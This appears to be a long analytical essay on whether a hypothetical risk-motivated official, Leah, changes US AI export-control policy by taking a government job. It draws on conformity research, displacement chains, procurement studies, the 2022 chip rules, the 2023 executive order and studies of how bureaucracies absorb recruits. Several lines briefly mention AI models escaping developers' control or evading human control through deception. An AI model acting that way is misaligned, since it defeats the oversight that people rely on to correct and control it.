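Allies also affect whether a person speaks up at all. Asch's students went along with the wrong answer on about a third of the critical trials, but on only 13% when one other person in the room gave the right answer. This effect changes a in the formula. If Leah, without an ally, pressed for the safer option only 60% of the time and r were also half as large, she would change 0.05 decisions a year on the invented figures. That is still two and a half times the 0.02 in the like-minded team, down from seven times.

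In Asch's experiments, people went along with the majority much less often when one other person broke from it, even if that person's answer was more wrong than the majority's. So an analyst at the next desk who opposes a licence because of China might make it easier for Leah to oppose it for her own reasons, even if he finds those reasons strange.

Moscovici and Nemeth thought that small minorities had an advantage. A lone dissenter attracts attention, and people infer that someone who risks rejection must be confident and committed. As the minority grows, the majority divides its attention among more people, and disagreeing seems less brave. But attention can also hurt a dissenter. Butera and colleagues cite research showing that groups talk more to a deviant, mostly to bring the person back into line, and that consistent deviants have less influence in close-knit groups, especially those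 that can easily reject them. Once Leah's probation is over, her agency can't easily dismiss her for an unwelcome paragraph, but her colleagues can stop inviting her to meetings.

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter described a related problem in her 1970s study of saleswomen at a large American company where nearly all their colleagues were men. She called members of such a small minority "tokens". The women worked under constant scrutiny, the men exaggerated the differences between the groups, and people tended to see the women as stereotypes instead of individuals. Her evidence applies to Leah only by analogy, since the women could not hide what set them apart and Leah can keep quiet about extinction until it is relevant. But once colleagues know her as the person who worries about AI killing everyone, they may read that worry into everything she writes, even a routine point about memory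 bandwidth.

How Leah argues also affects how persuasive she is. Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki compared actors who called every slide green with actors whose answers varied with the slide's brightness. The second group seemed more confident and persuaded more people, apparently because their answers followed a principle. Gabriel Mugny gave people texts in which political minorities argued for the same extreme position in different tones. Texts that were "absolutely" in favour on every theme generally shifted stated opinions less than texts that were "rather" in favour on some. Leah would do better to raise catastrophic misuse in the two decisions a year that bear on it than to add the same paragraph to all her memos.

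Moscovici also believed that minorities change private opinions more than public ones. After the original slide experiment, participants who had heard the consistent minority took a colour test alone and began to call shades green earlier than the control group did. If officials behave like this, a director might reject Leah's paragraph in March and write something similar in October without remembering where it came from, and the formula would not count Leah's influence. Moscovici's claim is disputed, and Latane and Wolf cite two studies from 1980 that failed to support it.

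### Alone, or in a cluster?

The square-root curve describes people influencing one person directly, but Leah's memo has to pass several people in turn. Suppose there are four reviewers and each has an even chance of cutting her paragraph. The paragraph then has a 1/16 chance of surviving. If one reviewer is an ally who is certain to keep it, the chance doubles to 1/8. With two allies it is 1/4, and with three it is 1/2. Each additional ally adds more than the one before, whereas on the square-root curve each adds less.

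The one-seventh condition can fail here. With no allies among the reviewers, Leah has one-quarter of the success she would have with two, so being rare is still an advantage. But she has only one-eighth of the success she would have with allies at three of the four reviewing desks. In that case joining the like-minded team is slightly better, even though the runner-up for that job would have done nearly as much as she would.

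In this example, the views of the other applicants determine b, and the views of the people already in the office affect r. Leah would do best in an office where she has allies above her and the next person on the shortlist doesn't share her concern. This could happen if, for example, a new deputy director had begun to worry about loss of control but the job advertisement had mentioned only trade policy. The offer would be less favourable if the deputy director also chose the shortlist, because the runner-up would then probably have the same worry. An ally can also make Leah redundant, since a reviewer who would keep her paragraph might have written it himself if she had left it out.

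People who advise risk-motivated officials as a group face the same question on a larger scale. Ten officials could join ten different offices or all join one. On the square-root curve, they would have 10 units of influence in total if they worked separately and about 3.2 if they worked together. But if an office ignores a concern until three people raise it, ten officials working separately would achieve nothing, and three groups of three would be far better. The experiments somewhat favour the smooth curve, since Gerard's study and the signature study both found an effect from one person, but in both, people risked almost nothing by going along with the others. Two or three officials who deal with the same decisions, perhaps in neighbouring offices, would get most of the benefit of mutual support without crowding into a unit that already agrees with them.

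### What the runner-up does next

The formula counts only the effect of Leah taking this job. But the person who doesn't get the job will go somewhere else, perhaps to a post that a third person would have filled, and that third person then takes a fourth person's place. This series of moves is a displacement chain. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, used it to criticise what he called the "Simple Analysis", which compares a person only with their replacement. His "Sophisticated Analysis" considers the effect of every move in the chain.

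Taking a job from someone who shares your concern can have a larger effect if that person then displaces someone indifferent elsewhere. Suppose Leah joins the testing centre, where the runner-up, Daniel, shares her concern. With the invented numbers, she changes only 0.02 decisions a year there. Daniel then takes the export-control job that she turned down and displaces someone indifferent. He presses for the safer option 70% of the time, and the person he displaces would have done so 10% of the time, so he adds 5 × 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.12 decisions a year. The total is 0.14, the same as if Leah had taken the export-control job herself.

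The results match because the middle terms cancel. If n and r are the same at every desk, the sum is n × r × [(a − b) + (b − c) + …], where c is the chance that the next person in the chain would press. Each middle term is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the difference between Leah and whoever ends up outside the offices that matter. So it doesn't matter which of these desks she takes, provided that everyone she displaces moves to another of them.

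That condition is hard to meet, because Daniel might give up on government after one rejection. If there is only a one-in-four chance that he takes the export-control job, and his other options contribute nothing, the expected total falls to 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. The lone voice must then contribute more than 0.05 instead of 0.02, so r must stay above roughly a third of its value in the like-minded team, up from one-seventh.

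*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes an optimistic version of this chain of job moves. A software developer takes a job at one charity, so the next-best candidate goes to a second charity and improves it, and the person displaced there improves a third. This works if the first developer values what all three charities do, but it works less well when people's priorities differ. Someone who competed with Leah for the same job probably shares some of her interests, but the person two moves further down the chain applied for a different job and is likely to resemble an average applicant.

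Suppose that three successive moves do 10, 6 and 4 units of good, as judged by the people who make them. If all of that good reduced existential risk, Leah would count 20 units for the chain. If only 100%, 30% and 5% of it does, she would count 12, of which 10 come from her own job. If the runner-up doesn't care about existential risk, the later shares could be close to zero. For example, a man who wanted to work on chip exports because of China may take a post on shipbuilding instead and do it very well. Leah can be glad of that as a citizen without counting it towards her aim.

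Some chains would weaken the case for Leah taking the post. A runner-up with a degree in machine learning could instead join a company building more powerful models. If Leah thinks that faster development raises the risk, sending a capable engineer there is a harm of accepting the post, and it could be larger than 0.02 decisions a year.

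## Can one official's outlook change what a government does?

The estimate of Leah's impact so far uses an invented 4% chance that pressing for a safer option changes the result. If the true chance is close to zero, it hardly matters who the runner-up is. The true chance depends on how much discretion officials have and on whether different people use it differently.

### Where an official has a choice

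In Leah's invented case, a Chinese company cannot buy advanced AI chips, so it legally rents time on them from a data centre in another country. Her office could try to stop this.

Someone first has to treat the rentals as a problem. Her director hears about more kinds of evasion than the office can pursue, and an analyst who has read the rental contracts can move one of them up the list. She can't make the secretary of commerce care about it, and a large company with access to the cabinet can get attention faster than she can. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, the people steering American AI policy in June 2026 were mostly political appointees. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the point of contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic, a leading AI developer, although he doesn't oversee AI testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the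 letter that put export controls on Anthropic.

Once the secretary asks for advice, officials decide which options to offer. A memo might list three: leave the rentals alone, make data centres report their large customers, or require a licence for each contract. The secretary may never learn that the office also considered a cap on how much computing power one customer can rent. A British minister depends on officials in the same way. 80,000 Hours argues that elected officials are generalists, so specialists not only carry out their decisions but also inform their priorities and strategy. But other departments will also read the memo, and an experienced appointee will ask what is missing.

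Suppose the secretary chooses reporting. The office then has to define a "large customer". If the rule covers anyone who rents more than 1,000 chips from one provider, a company can avoid it by renting 900 from each of two providers. If the rule covers the total computation used to train a model, splitting the order won't help, but data centres will complain that they can't see what their customers are doing. Few senior people will have a view on this. A new analyst with a degree in machine learning has more say at this point than at any other, because her superiors probably can't do the work themselves.

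The office also has unusual freedom to choose whom to consult, because American export rules are largely exempt from the usual duty to invite public comments before a rule takes effect. Cloud companies will call Leah's director whether or not she calls them, and if she speaks only to them, she will hear mainly about the cost of compliance. An engineer who trains large models could tell her whether someone can usefully combine chips from two sites.

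After the rule takes effect, staff decide which tips to investigate and which reports to query. An overworked official who spends only ten minutes on a suspicious contract can let it through. If the rule required licences, the Defense, State and Energy departments would normally review applications alongside Commerce, so Leah could delay an application or argue against it but could not refuse it alone.

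Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees 80,000 Hours interviewed could give an example of having a large positive effect. Some had started programmes worth tens of millions of dollars, and others had saved the public hundreds of millions. They said they more often did good by stopping policies that would have caused unintended harm. 80,000 Hours could not check these stories, and people remember their own successes well. Policies stopped at the drafting stage also leave little evidence to check.

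### Does the post decide what the official thinks?

Rufus Miles, a senior American civil servant, would have doubted that Leah's outlook mattered much. In the late 1940s he ran the Bureau of the Budget branch that reviewed labour and welfare spending. The blog post *Miles' Law* (2018) reproduces his account of an examiner on his staff who had been especially critical of one agency, which then offered him a better-paid job. The examiner wanted to stay at the Bureau, but he had three children to support and Miles couldn't give him a raise, so he left.

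Miles predicted that within three or four months the examiner would be defending his new agency and criticising the Bureau. A colleague protested that the man was much too fair-minded for that. The change took about two months longer than Miles had estimated, and the colleague suggested calling the result Miles's law: where you stand depends on where you sit. Miles would have been disappointed if the examiner had not argued for the agency's budget, since that was now his job.

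If Miles's law held strictly, Leah and the runner-up would recommend the same things, because they would have the same job. But Miles's evidence is one man's position on one subject, and the man's new job determined which side he took, since an agency's budget officer asks for more money. An export analyst's job description doesn't specify how to count rented chips, or whether to mention that a model trained on them could escape its developers' control.

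Miles also allowed for differences between individuals. One of the maxims he attached to his law is that subordinates need courage and tenacity to make their bosses hear unwelcome things, which would be odd advice if everyone in the same post behaved alike.

### Officials who do the same job

A better test would compare many officials in similar posts. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) does this with 16 million public purchases in Russia between 2011 and 2016. It covers standard goods, for which the buyer's task is to pay as little as possible within the rules. A procurement officer runs an auction on behalf of a school, hospital or ministry. Many officers buy for several organisations, and many organisations use several officers, so the researchers could see what happened to prices when an organisation switched officers.

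Prices moved sharply when an organisation changed officers. They fell by 18% on average when an officer from the best quarter replaced one from the worst. Prices had not generally been moving towards the new level beforehand, which suggests that the officers caused the difference.

Best and colleagues report that officers and organisations together explain 39% of the variation in prices, with about half of that due to individual officers. The 39% compares standard deviations, 0.49 for the combined effect against 1.28 for prices on a logarithmic scale. Statisticians more often report a share of the variance, which is the square of that ratio, or about 15%. The preferred estimate for officers alone is 21%, or about 4% of the variance. Individual officers still matter in practice, since 18% is a lot to save on a hospital's supplies, but the reported percentages make them sound more dominant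 than they are.

The good officers attracted more bidders, bought more often and made fewer paperwork mistakes. In one auction for an orphanage's winter boots, the officer disqualified a firm because its application didn't give the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid nearly the maximum price. The rules allowed the officer to disqualify the firm, but another officer might have asked it for the measurement.

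The effects of a change in national policy also varied with the officials who carried it out. Russia began to favour domestic goods by paying winning suppliers of foreign goods only 85% of their bids. Prices fell by 12% on purchases run by the least effective quarter of officials and by 0.7% on those run by the most effective quarter. Best and colleagues suggest that the preference drew local firms into auctions that used to have too few bidders.

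This is strong evidence that officials are not interchangeable. It is weaker evidence that outlook matters, because all the officers were supposed to want the same thing, a low price, and some were better at getting it. Leah's case depends on her wanting something different from what the runner-up wants.

### Officials who disagree with the president

*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) comes closer to measuring that. It matched American federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the party of many officials. The share of Democrats among political appointees was 49 percentage points higher under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. The party makeup of the career civil service barely changed, so at any time many career officials were working for a president from the other party.

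Spenkuch and colleagues then looked at about 1.08 million contracts for services and works, overseen by more than 15,000 procurement officers. They compared each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with that officer's contracts under a president of the other party, keeping the type of post the same so that only the match with the president changed.

| | Average overrun, as a share of expected cost | Increase when officer and president differ |
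|---|---|---|
| All contracts | 18.6% | about 1 percentage point |
| Contracts of at least $25,000 | 28.2% | 1.8 points |
| Smaller contracts | 11.6% | 0.4 points (not statistically significant) |

The effect was about the same size for Democrats and Republicans. Among contracts expected to last 148 days or more, those with mismatched officers also ran later. Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that these officers were getting harder work. They think the likely cause is low morale, because federal employees in a separate survey reported less effort and less attachment to their agency's mission when the other party held the White House.

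An official's politics therefore affect even routine work, and have more effect in complicated cases, where the official has more to decide. But the effect is small, and it doesn't show officials steering policy towards their own goals. A Democrat who puts less effort into monitoring a Republican administration's building contract doesn't advance Democratic policy by doing so. Party membership is also only a rough guide to outlook, and the study didn't measure views on AI. If anything, the result is a warning that Leah might do her ordinary work slightly worse, without noticing, under a president whose AI policy she considered reckless.

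### Why superiors give some officials more room

Leah will have more influence if her superiors choose to give her discretion. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) offers an explanation of when they would, using a model with two types of official. "Zealots" care how policy turns out, and "slackers" care only about their pay. The word "zealot" is harsher than its definition, which covers both Leah and the analyst at the next desk who worries about the Chinese army.

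The legislature first decides how far an official may depart from its own preferred policy. The official then decides whether to work at becoming an expert in the subject, though that expertise is worth much less outside government. An expert can see circumstances that the legislature can't and adjust the policy to fit them. Later, the official chooses between staying and taking a better-paid job elsewhere.

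In the model, slackers, who don't care about policy, always leave for better pay, so they never bother to learn the subject. A zealot may stay if the job lets her shape policy. The legislature can't reward expertise with money, so it offers experts wider discretion, which only zealots value. It knows that they will bend policy somewhat towards their own preferences, and accepts this to get expert officials. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a government can't count on officials who are both expert and indifferent to policy, although reformers had hoped for such officials.

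A zealot who has become an expert stays if

(policy with her in the post) − (policy she expects under a successor) ≥ pay given up

where she values policy in the same units as pay. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that she values policy at 10 if she stays and uses her wider discretion. She values it at 6 if a zealot replaces her and learns the job, and at 4 if a slacker does. She could earn 5 more elsewhere.

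| Chance that the successor is a zealot | Expected policy if she leaves | Gain from staying | Choice (pay given up: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 | 5.8 | Stays |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | Indifferent |
| 80% | 5.6 | 4.4 | Leaves |

When zealots are common, each can take the higher salary and leave the work to the others, but when they are rare, a zealot who leaves will probably hand the work to someone who doesn't care. Gailmard and Patty add that she would have an even stronger reason to stay if her successor wanted a different policy. Leah's successor, for example, might oppose testing American models.

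Job security matters in the model because people won't spend years learning a specialised subject if they may lose the job before they can use what they learned. On this reasoning, Schedule Policy/Career gives people less reason to become experts in the posts it covers. The administration would answer that those experts were moving policy away from what voters chose, and experts in the model do this too.

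Gailmard and Patty didn't test their model on data. The legislature in it can't punish an official for how a policy turned out, but Leah's director can give her next memo to someone else. The model is useful to Leah for its account of what earns an official discretion. Her superiors would give it to her for her understanding of how to count rented chips, not for her concern about extinction. The further her aims are from theirs, the more they risk by trusting her.

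### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the export-control bureau in Leah's department published a rule requiring a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips or equipment for making advanced chips there. Several people with a known interest in severe risks from AI had worked on related policy. In 2007, Jason Matheny published an academic paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. He later founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In 2020 and 2021, CSET researchers proposed tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment. Matheny worked on technology and national security in the White House from 2021 until mid-2022. Saif Khan, who had written some of CSET's work on chips, joined the National Security Council.

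Other people had more formal authority. Alan Estevez, a political appointee who had spent most of his career at the Defense Department, ran the bureau that issued the rule. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said three weeks earlier that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. The government justified the rule by citing Chinese weapons, military planning and surveillance. The first Trump administration had already restricted chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei and pressed the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced chip-making machines. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes national security hawks and effective altruists as making much the same case for export controls.

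So Washington would probably have tightened the controls even if nobody involved had feared extinction. The public record doesn't show who drafted which part of the rule. People from CSET may have influenced the rule's timing and how much it focused on AI chips, and they had certainly worked out many of the details before most officials were interested.

The wording shows how much one technical choice can matter. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and how fast it exchanged data with other chips (600 gigabytes a second). Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The department removed the data-exchange test a year later. An official who had persuaded colleagues to leave it out in 2022 would have closed the gap a year sooner,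 whatever their motive.

Matheny was head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, by the time of that revision. The Washington Examiner quotes him telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls". Given the date, he probably meant the revision, not the original rule. He was speaking from outside government and describing his own organisation's success to his own staff.

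The licensing system survives, but it restricts less. The second Trump administration dropped a planned worldwide extension in May 2025. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing Chinese orders for chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. By the rule's measure, the H200 has about three times the processing power of the A100. Case-by-case review gives people in posts like Leah's more work and some discretion, although the president himself announced that he would allow the sales.

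People who fear extinction from AI disagree about whether the controls reduce the risk. Supporters hope a longer American lead would leave time for caution. Critics worry that the controls push China to build its own chips and make later cooperation harder. So even a risk-motivated official who was fully responsible for the rule might have increased the risk.

### The reporting threshold of October 2023

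President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required the Commerce Department to make companies report on the training of very large models, the protection of the finished models against theft, and the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Few models, if any, had reached 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order.

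Concern about existential risk is much easier to find in the order than in the chip rule. The order defined the models of concern by the serious dangers they might pose, and gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. An official who had thought only about terrorists and hackers could easily have left out the third example.

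Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work on the order. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, had come from CSET. At the October 2023 meeting, Matheny also told RAND's staff that its analyses had informed a "key executive action" due the following week. None of this shows who proposed the threshold or wrote the words about human control.

By then, the runner-up for any of these jobs would probably also have heard of the danger. ChatGPT had been public for eleven months. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July, leading companies had promised the White House to test their models before release. Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had grown more worried after watching a Mission: Impossible film with an AI villain.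 Most of the order dealt with other issues, such as discrimination, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI, which had their own advocates.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it, so whoever fought for the clause got a short period of federal reporting.

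The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations lasted longer, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define which models it covers. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. Individuals have a better claim to credit for a choice like this than for the chip controls as a whole, because a small group can settle a technical definition and few senior officials will have firm views about it. Whoever chose 10²⁶ probably affected which companies California regulates today, even though the figure was meant to be temporary, until the Commerce Department set its own.

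## Do institutions change the people who join them?

The estimates so far assume that Leah will want the same things in five years as she does now, and will press for them just as often. She may not. Absorption is the process by which an official comes to pursue the institution's ordinary priorities in place of the aim she joined with. A fully absorbed Leah would make the same choices as the runner-up, so the Commerce Department might as well have hired him. (Leaders can also redirect an agency by order, but that requires no change in its staff.)

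Suppose five years from now Leah drafts a memo on rented chips and leaves out the chance that a model trained on them could escape its developers' control. She may no longer believe that this is a serious danger. She may believe it just as firmly but think it doesn't belong in this memo. Or she may have had only an hour to write the memo and used it to define "large customer". Her director would read the same text in all three cases. A friend who wanted to help would have to argue with her in the first case, encourage her in the second, and get her a lighter workload in the third.

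### When the procedure becomes the purpose

In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton described how an official's values can change without anyone trying to change them. He argued that a large organisation needs staff who follow its procedures reliably, so it trains and rewards them for doing so. In time they come to value the procedure for its own sake, even where it defeats its purpose, which Merton called the displacement of goals. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived in the country for five continuous years, even though he had spent part of that time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition.

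Leah wants to control chips because someone might use them to train a dangerous model. If her managers praise her for closing licence applications on time, she may come to feel that she has done her job well when her decisions are prompt and legally sound, whatever the chips are for.

Thomson (1968) describes something similar in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, from his time as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House between 1961 and 1966. A typical desk officer inherited a policy towards a country and saw his job as keeping it intact, like a museum curator, until he handed it to his successor two to four years later. Officials who did this tended to be promoted. Thomson conceded that such inertia can also stop rash changes. An analyst who defends the existing chip rules out of habit might protect them from a careless new appointee, but she would defend bad rules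 just as much.

People who warn against joining institutions often use the word "co-optation", which Philip Selznick made famous in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He defined it as bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to protect it from threats. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency founded in 1933 to develop a poor region, needed local support, so it gave established farming interests a large part in running its agricultural programme. The arrangement protected the Authority, but its agricultural staff took on the outlook of the farming interests and came to oppose other federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers.

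In Selznick's best-known case, the newcomers changed the institution at least as much as it changed them. They could do this because the Authority needed something they could withhold. Leah can withhold only her labour, not members or votes. A famous AI researcher who joins a government advisory board is in a stronger position, because the board would lose some credibility if he quit. Selznick also distinguished between sharing real power and sharing only responsibility for the results or the appearance of power. The researcher would need to find out which the board was offering.

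### Keeping quiet now to be heard later

Thomson's "effectiveness trap" explains why officials who still disagree with a policy stop saying so. An official's most important asset is a reputation for effectiveness, which depends on training, style and connections, and he can lose it by objecting too often. He therefore gives way on today's issue to keep his influence over the next one. The same reasoning keeps him from resigning, because outside government he would lose whatever small chance he had of preventing something bad.

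Each decision to stay silent can be sensible. In her first year, Leah says nothing about loss of control because she is on probation. In her second, a new director has just arrived and she wants to make a good impression. In her third, she is up for promotion and would clearly have more influence one grade higher. But the argument for building influence first doesn't include a point at which she should start using it.

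Thomson saw even rich and famous senior officials fall into the trap, staying silent for fear of losing their connection with power. He thought officials were more reluctant to resign in the American system, where a departing cabinet member has no seat in parliament to return to.

Officials who did speak up could become harmless in another way, which Thomson called the "domestication" of dissenters. Once George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and periodically asked him to make his case. Ball presumably felt he had fought for what was right, the others felt they had heard the opposing view, and the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he too had enjoyed being his employer's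 "favorite dove".

If Leah's director regularly invited her to explain how AI might kill everyone, then thanked her without acting on what she said, she would still be pressing for the safer option as often as before. In the formula for her impact, the difference between her behaviour and the runner-up's would stay at 0.7, but r, the chance that pressing changes the result, would fall towards zero.

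The economist Albert Hirschman took up Thomson's account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that colleagues can discount a dissenter's objections once his role is recognised and he becomes predictable, and that objections carry more weight when the person making them might leave. He also explained why insiders postpone leaving. Unlike a customer who stops buying a bad product, an official who resigns over a dangerous policy still has to live in the country that carries it out. The worse the policy becomes, the more important it seems to stay and moderate it.

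Leah's main reason for joining makes this harder to resist. She took the job because the runner-up would not have cared about extinction, and her successor might not care either. In Gailmard and Patty's model, too, an official who cares about policy has more reason to stay when such officials are rare. This argument for staying might be correct, but she could make it in any year, including one in which she had achieved nothing.

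Thomson was one participant, writing after he had left the government and during a war he opposed. He didn't count the doubters who kept quiet or compare them with people who had objected early and often. He allowed that things might have got worse faster if Ball had stayed silent or left sooner. His account shows how people, even capable ones, can talk themselves into silence, but Leah can't use it to estimate how likely she is to do the same.

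### Too busy to care

Some of the doubters Thomson knew had little time left for making policy. Their superiors assigned them to answer critics of the war because they understood those critics. One senior colleague, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations for the war, drafting replies to important opponents and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to its title, *Why Vietnam*.

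A department could use Leah in the same way. If she gets on well with AI safety researchers, her superiors may often send her to conferences on catastrophic risk to reassure the researchers about decisions she had no part in, but include her in few of the meetings that affect that risk.

Thomson gave even more weight to exhaustion. Many of the people running the war had been in their jobs for four to seven years. He thought tiredness had worn away their imagination and sense of priorities, leaving them with neither the time nor the temperament for new ideas. Officials with urgent routine work, such as fifty licence applications due on Friday, can easily put off a worry about something that has never happened.

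Ordinary workloads can have this effect without a war. Kjeldsen (2012), in *Dynamics of Public Service Motivation*, interviewed Danish social work students and then again after they had started work. They had chosen the profession to help vulnerable people. Some now had so much to do that they telephoned clients instead of visiting them, though nobody had persuaded them that the visits were useless. One kept her conversations short so that she would have fewer notes to write up.

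### What happens to motivation in a first job?

Kjeldsen and Jacobsen (2013), in *Public Service Motivation and Employment Sector*, surveyed Danish physiotherapy students before and after they took their first jobs. Their public service motivation did not predict whether they preferred or got a public-sector job, and it fell sharply once they started work. It fell less in public organisations than in private ones, so a gap between the sectors opened after people had joined. In this group, the workplace explained the gap better than selection did.

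Kjeldsen and Jacobsen interpret the fall as a shock on entering working life. The two measurements in the panels in Kjeldsen's dissertation, which covers the same research, were one to two years apart, so the results describe the start of a career and can't show whether motivation later recovers. Finishing a degree also changes much else in a person's life, which could contribute to the fall.

The dissertation's survey of social workers measured several parts of this motivation separately. After they started work, their compassion fell substantially, their commitment to the public interest stayed about the same, and their wish to take part in making policy rose. One interviewee had cared only about close contact with clients as a student, but once employed she began to look for projects that would improve the whole service. Leah could change in a similar way, becoming keener on making policy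 while thinking less about the people it is meant to protect.

The interviews also show how colleagues teach a newcomer what she can say. Seven of the social workers in public jobs reported that managers and colleagues had immediately told them not to use "the pity argument". They could not ask for more help just because they felt sorry for a client, and had to state objectively what he needed and why. Team managers reinforced this at weekly meetings about difficult cases. One newcomer felt at first that she didn't belong, because her manager heard pity in whatever she said. Another accepted the rule as a challenge and came to agree that clients who could work should do so.

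An export-control office might have an unspoken rule against raising "the extinction argument". Leah could obey it by putting her concern in terms her colleagues accept, such as how much computing power a customer can assemble without anyone knowing. That might make her more persuasive. But if she only ever uses those terms, she may gradually forget her original concern, or stop noticing dangers they don't cover.

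### Do officials take on their institution's beliefs?

The European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws, is a good place to look for such change because its rules require staff to put the European interest above national ones, and many of them stay for decades. Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, surveyed its top permanent officials in 1996 and 2002 and received 198 responses. (Socialisation is the process by which people take on the norms of a group they have joined.) These officials were more pro-European than the public. Across thirteen policy areas, an average of 65% of them wanted decisions made at the European level, compared with 53% of ordinary citizens.

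Hooghe found little evidence that working at the Commission made officials more supportive of European authority. On a seven-point scale of support, each additional year of service was associated with an increase of only 0.014 points, or one point in 71 years, and the association was not statistically significant.

Officials' experiences elsewhere explained much more. With other factors held at their averages, those from strongly federal countries, where people are used to several levels of government, scored about 5.7, compared with 3.8 for those from the most centralised countries. Officials who had spent longer in a national civil service were slightly less supportive. Hooghe had no data on people who never applied or whom the Commission rejected, so she could not measure selection itself. Still, her results suggest that these officials had mostly formed their views before they joined.

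The exception matters to Leah, who has just finished her master's degree. Among the 78 officials who had joined before they turned thirty, each year of service went with an increase of 0.077 points, or one point in 13 years. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 7 years to 70. Hooghe's explanation is that new experiences most affect people who have few earlier ones to compare them with. Leah has never worked in another office, so she would find it hard to tell which of her new colleagues' habits are peculiar to this one. But she would arrive with firmer views on AI risk than most recruits her age have on any part of their department's work.

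Hooghe compared officials who had served for different lengths of time, instead of following the same people. In *Do International Institutions Matter?*, Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues (2018) tried to correct this with two anonymous surveys of Commission staff, from 2008 and 2014. They matched respondents by age, sex, nationality, education, department and year of entry, and found 165 people who appeared to have answered both. Over those six years, most of these people changed their views little on how much power the Commission should have. Views shifted slightly towards the Commission's side, but Murdoch and colleagues call this shift very weak. The average respondent had already served for more than ten years, so any early change would have happened before the first survey.

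Murdoch and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the Commission does shape its officials' values. Their evidence comes from reorganisations between the surveys that broke up some departments and left others alone. If working in a stable group gradually changes people's views, breaking up the group should interrupt or reverse that change, so views should develop differently in the restructured departments than in the others. They also report that the strength of the effect depended on sex and age at entry. However, only about 43 of the matched officials, roughly a quarter, worked in restructured departments. Officials who resented a reorganisation could also think less of the Commission for a while, even if it had never changed their values.

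Together, the studies suggest that Leah is more likely to lose energy than to change her beliefs completely. The Commission tries to instil its official view about European authority, but the Commerce Department has no official view about extinction. Leah's concern is therefore more likely to fade from disuse than because someone argues her out of it.

People who leave can also make absorption look more or less common than it is. Several of the social workers in Kjeldsen's research who had ended up in jobs they didn't want were thinking of quitting. If the officials who disagree most with an office resign, those who remain will look converted even though nobody has changed their mind. But if absorbed officials lose touch with the effective altruism movement, people in the movement will hear mostly from those who kept their aims.

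### How many people lose the aim anyway?

Effective altruists call a gradual loss of commitment "value drift", and some have tried to measure it among themselves. In 2018 Joey Savoie, who helps start charities, published data on 38 people he had known in the movement five years earlier, and judged that many of them had drifted away. He chose the people and made the judgements himself, so the sample may not represent the movement. Peter Hurford later used the movement's own surveys to estimate how long people stay, but someone who stops answering the surveys may still be working on the problem.

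Neither dataset isolates the effect of working in government, but they do suggest a fairer comparison for Leah. If she would probably lose some of her commitment at a think tank or an AI company too, only the additional loss from working in government counts against the government job. Nobody seems to have followed risk-motivated officials and similar people in other jobs for long enough to measure that difference.

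### Five years in the same formula

The formula for changed decisions, n × (a − b) × r, can also cover several years. The numbers in this example are invented. Leah's office again makes five relevant decisions a year. As she gains experience and is promoted, r rises from 0.02 to 0.10 in equal steps. The gap between her and the runner-up, a − b, starts at 0.7, and in the absorbed case it shrinks by 20% a year.

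| Year | r | Changed decisions, gap stays at 0.70 | Shrinking gap | Changed decisions, shrinking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Total | | 1.05 | | 0.60 |

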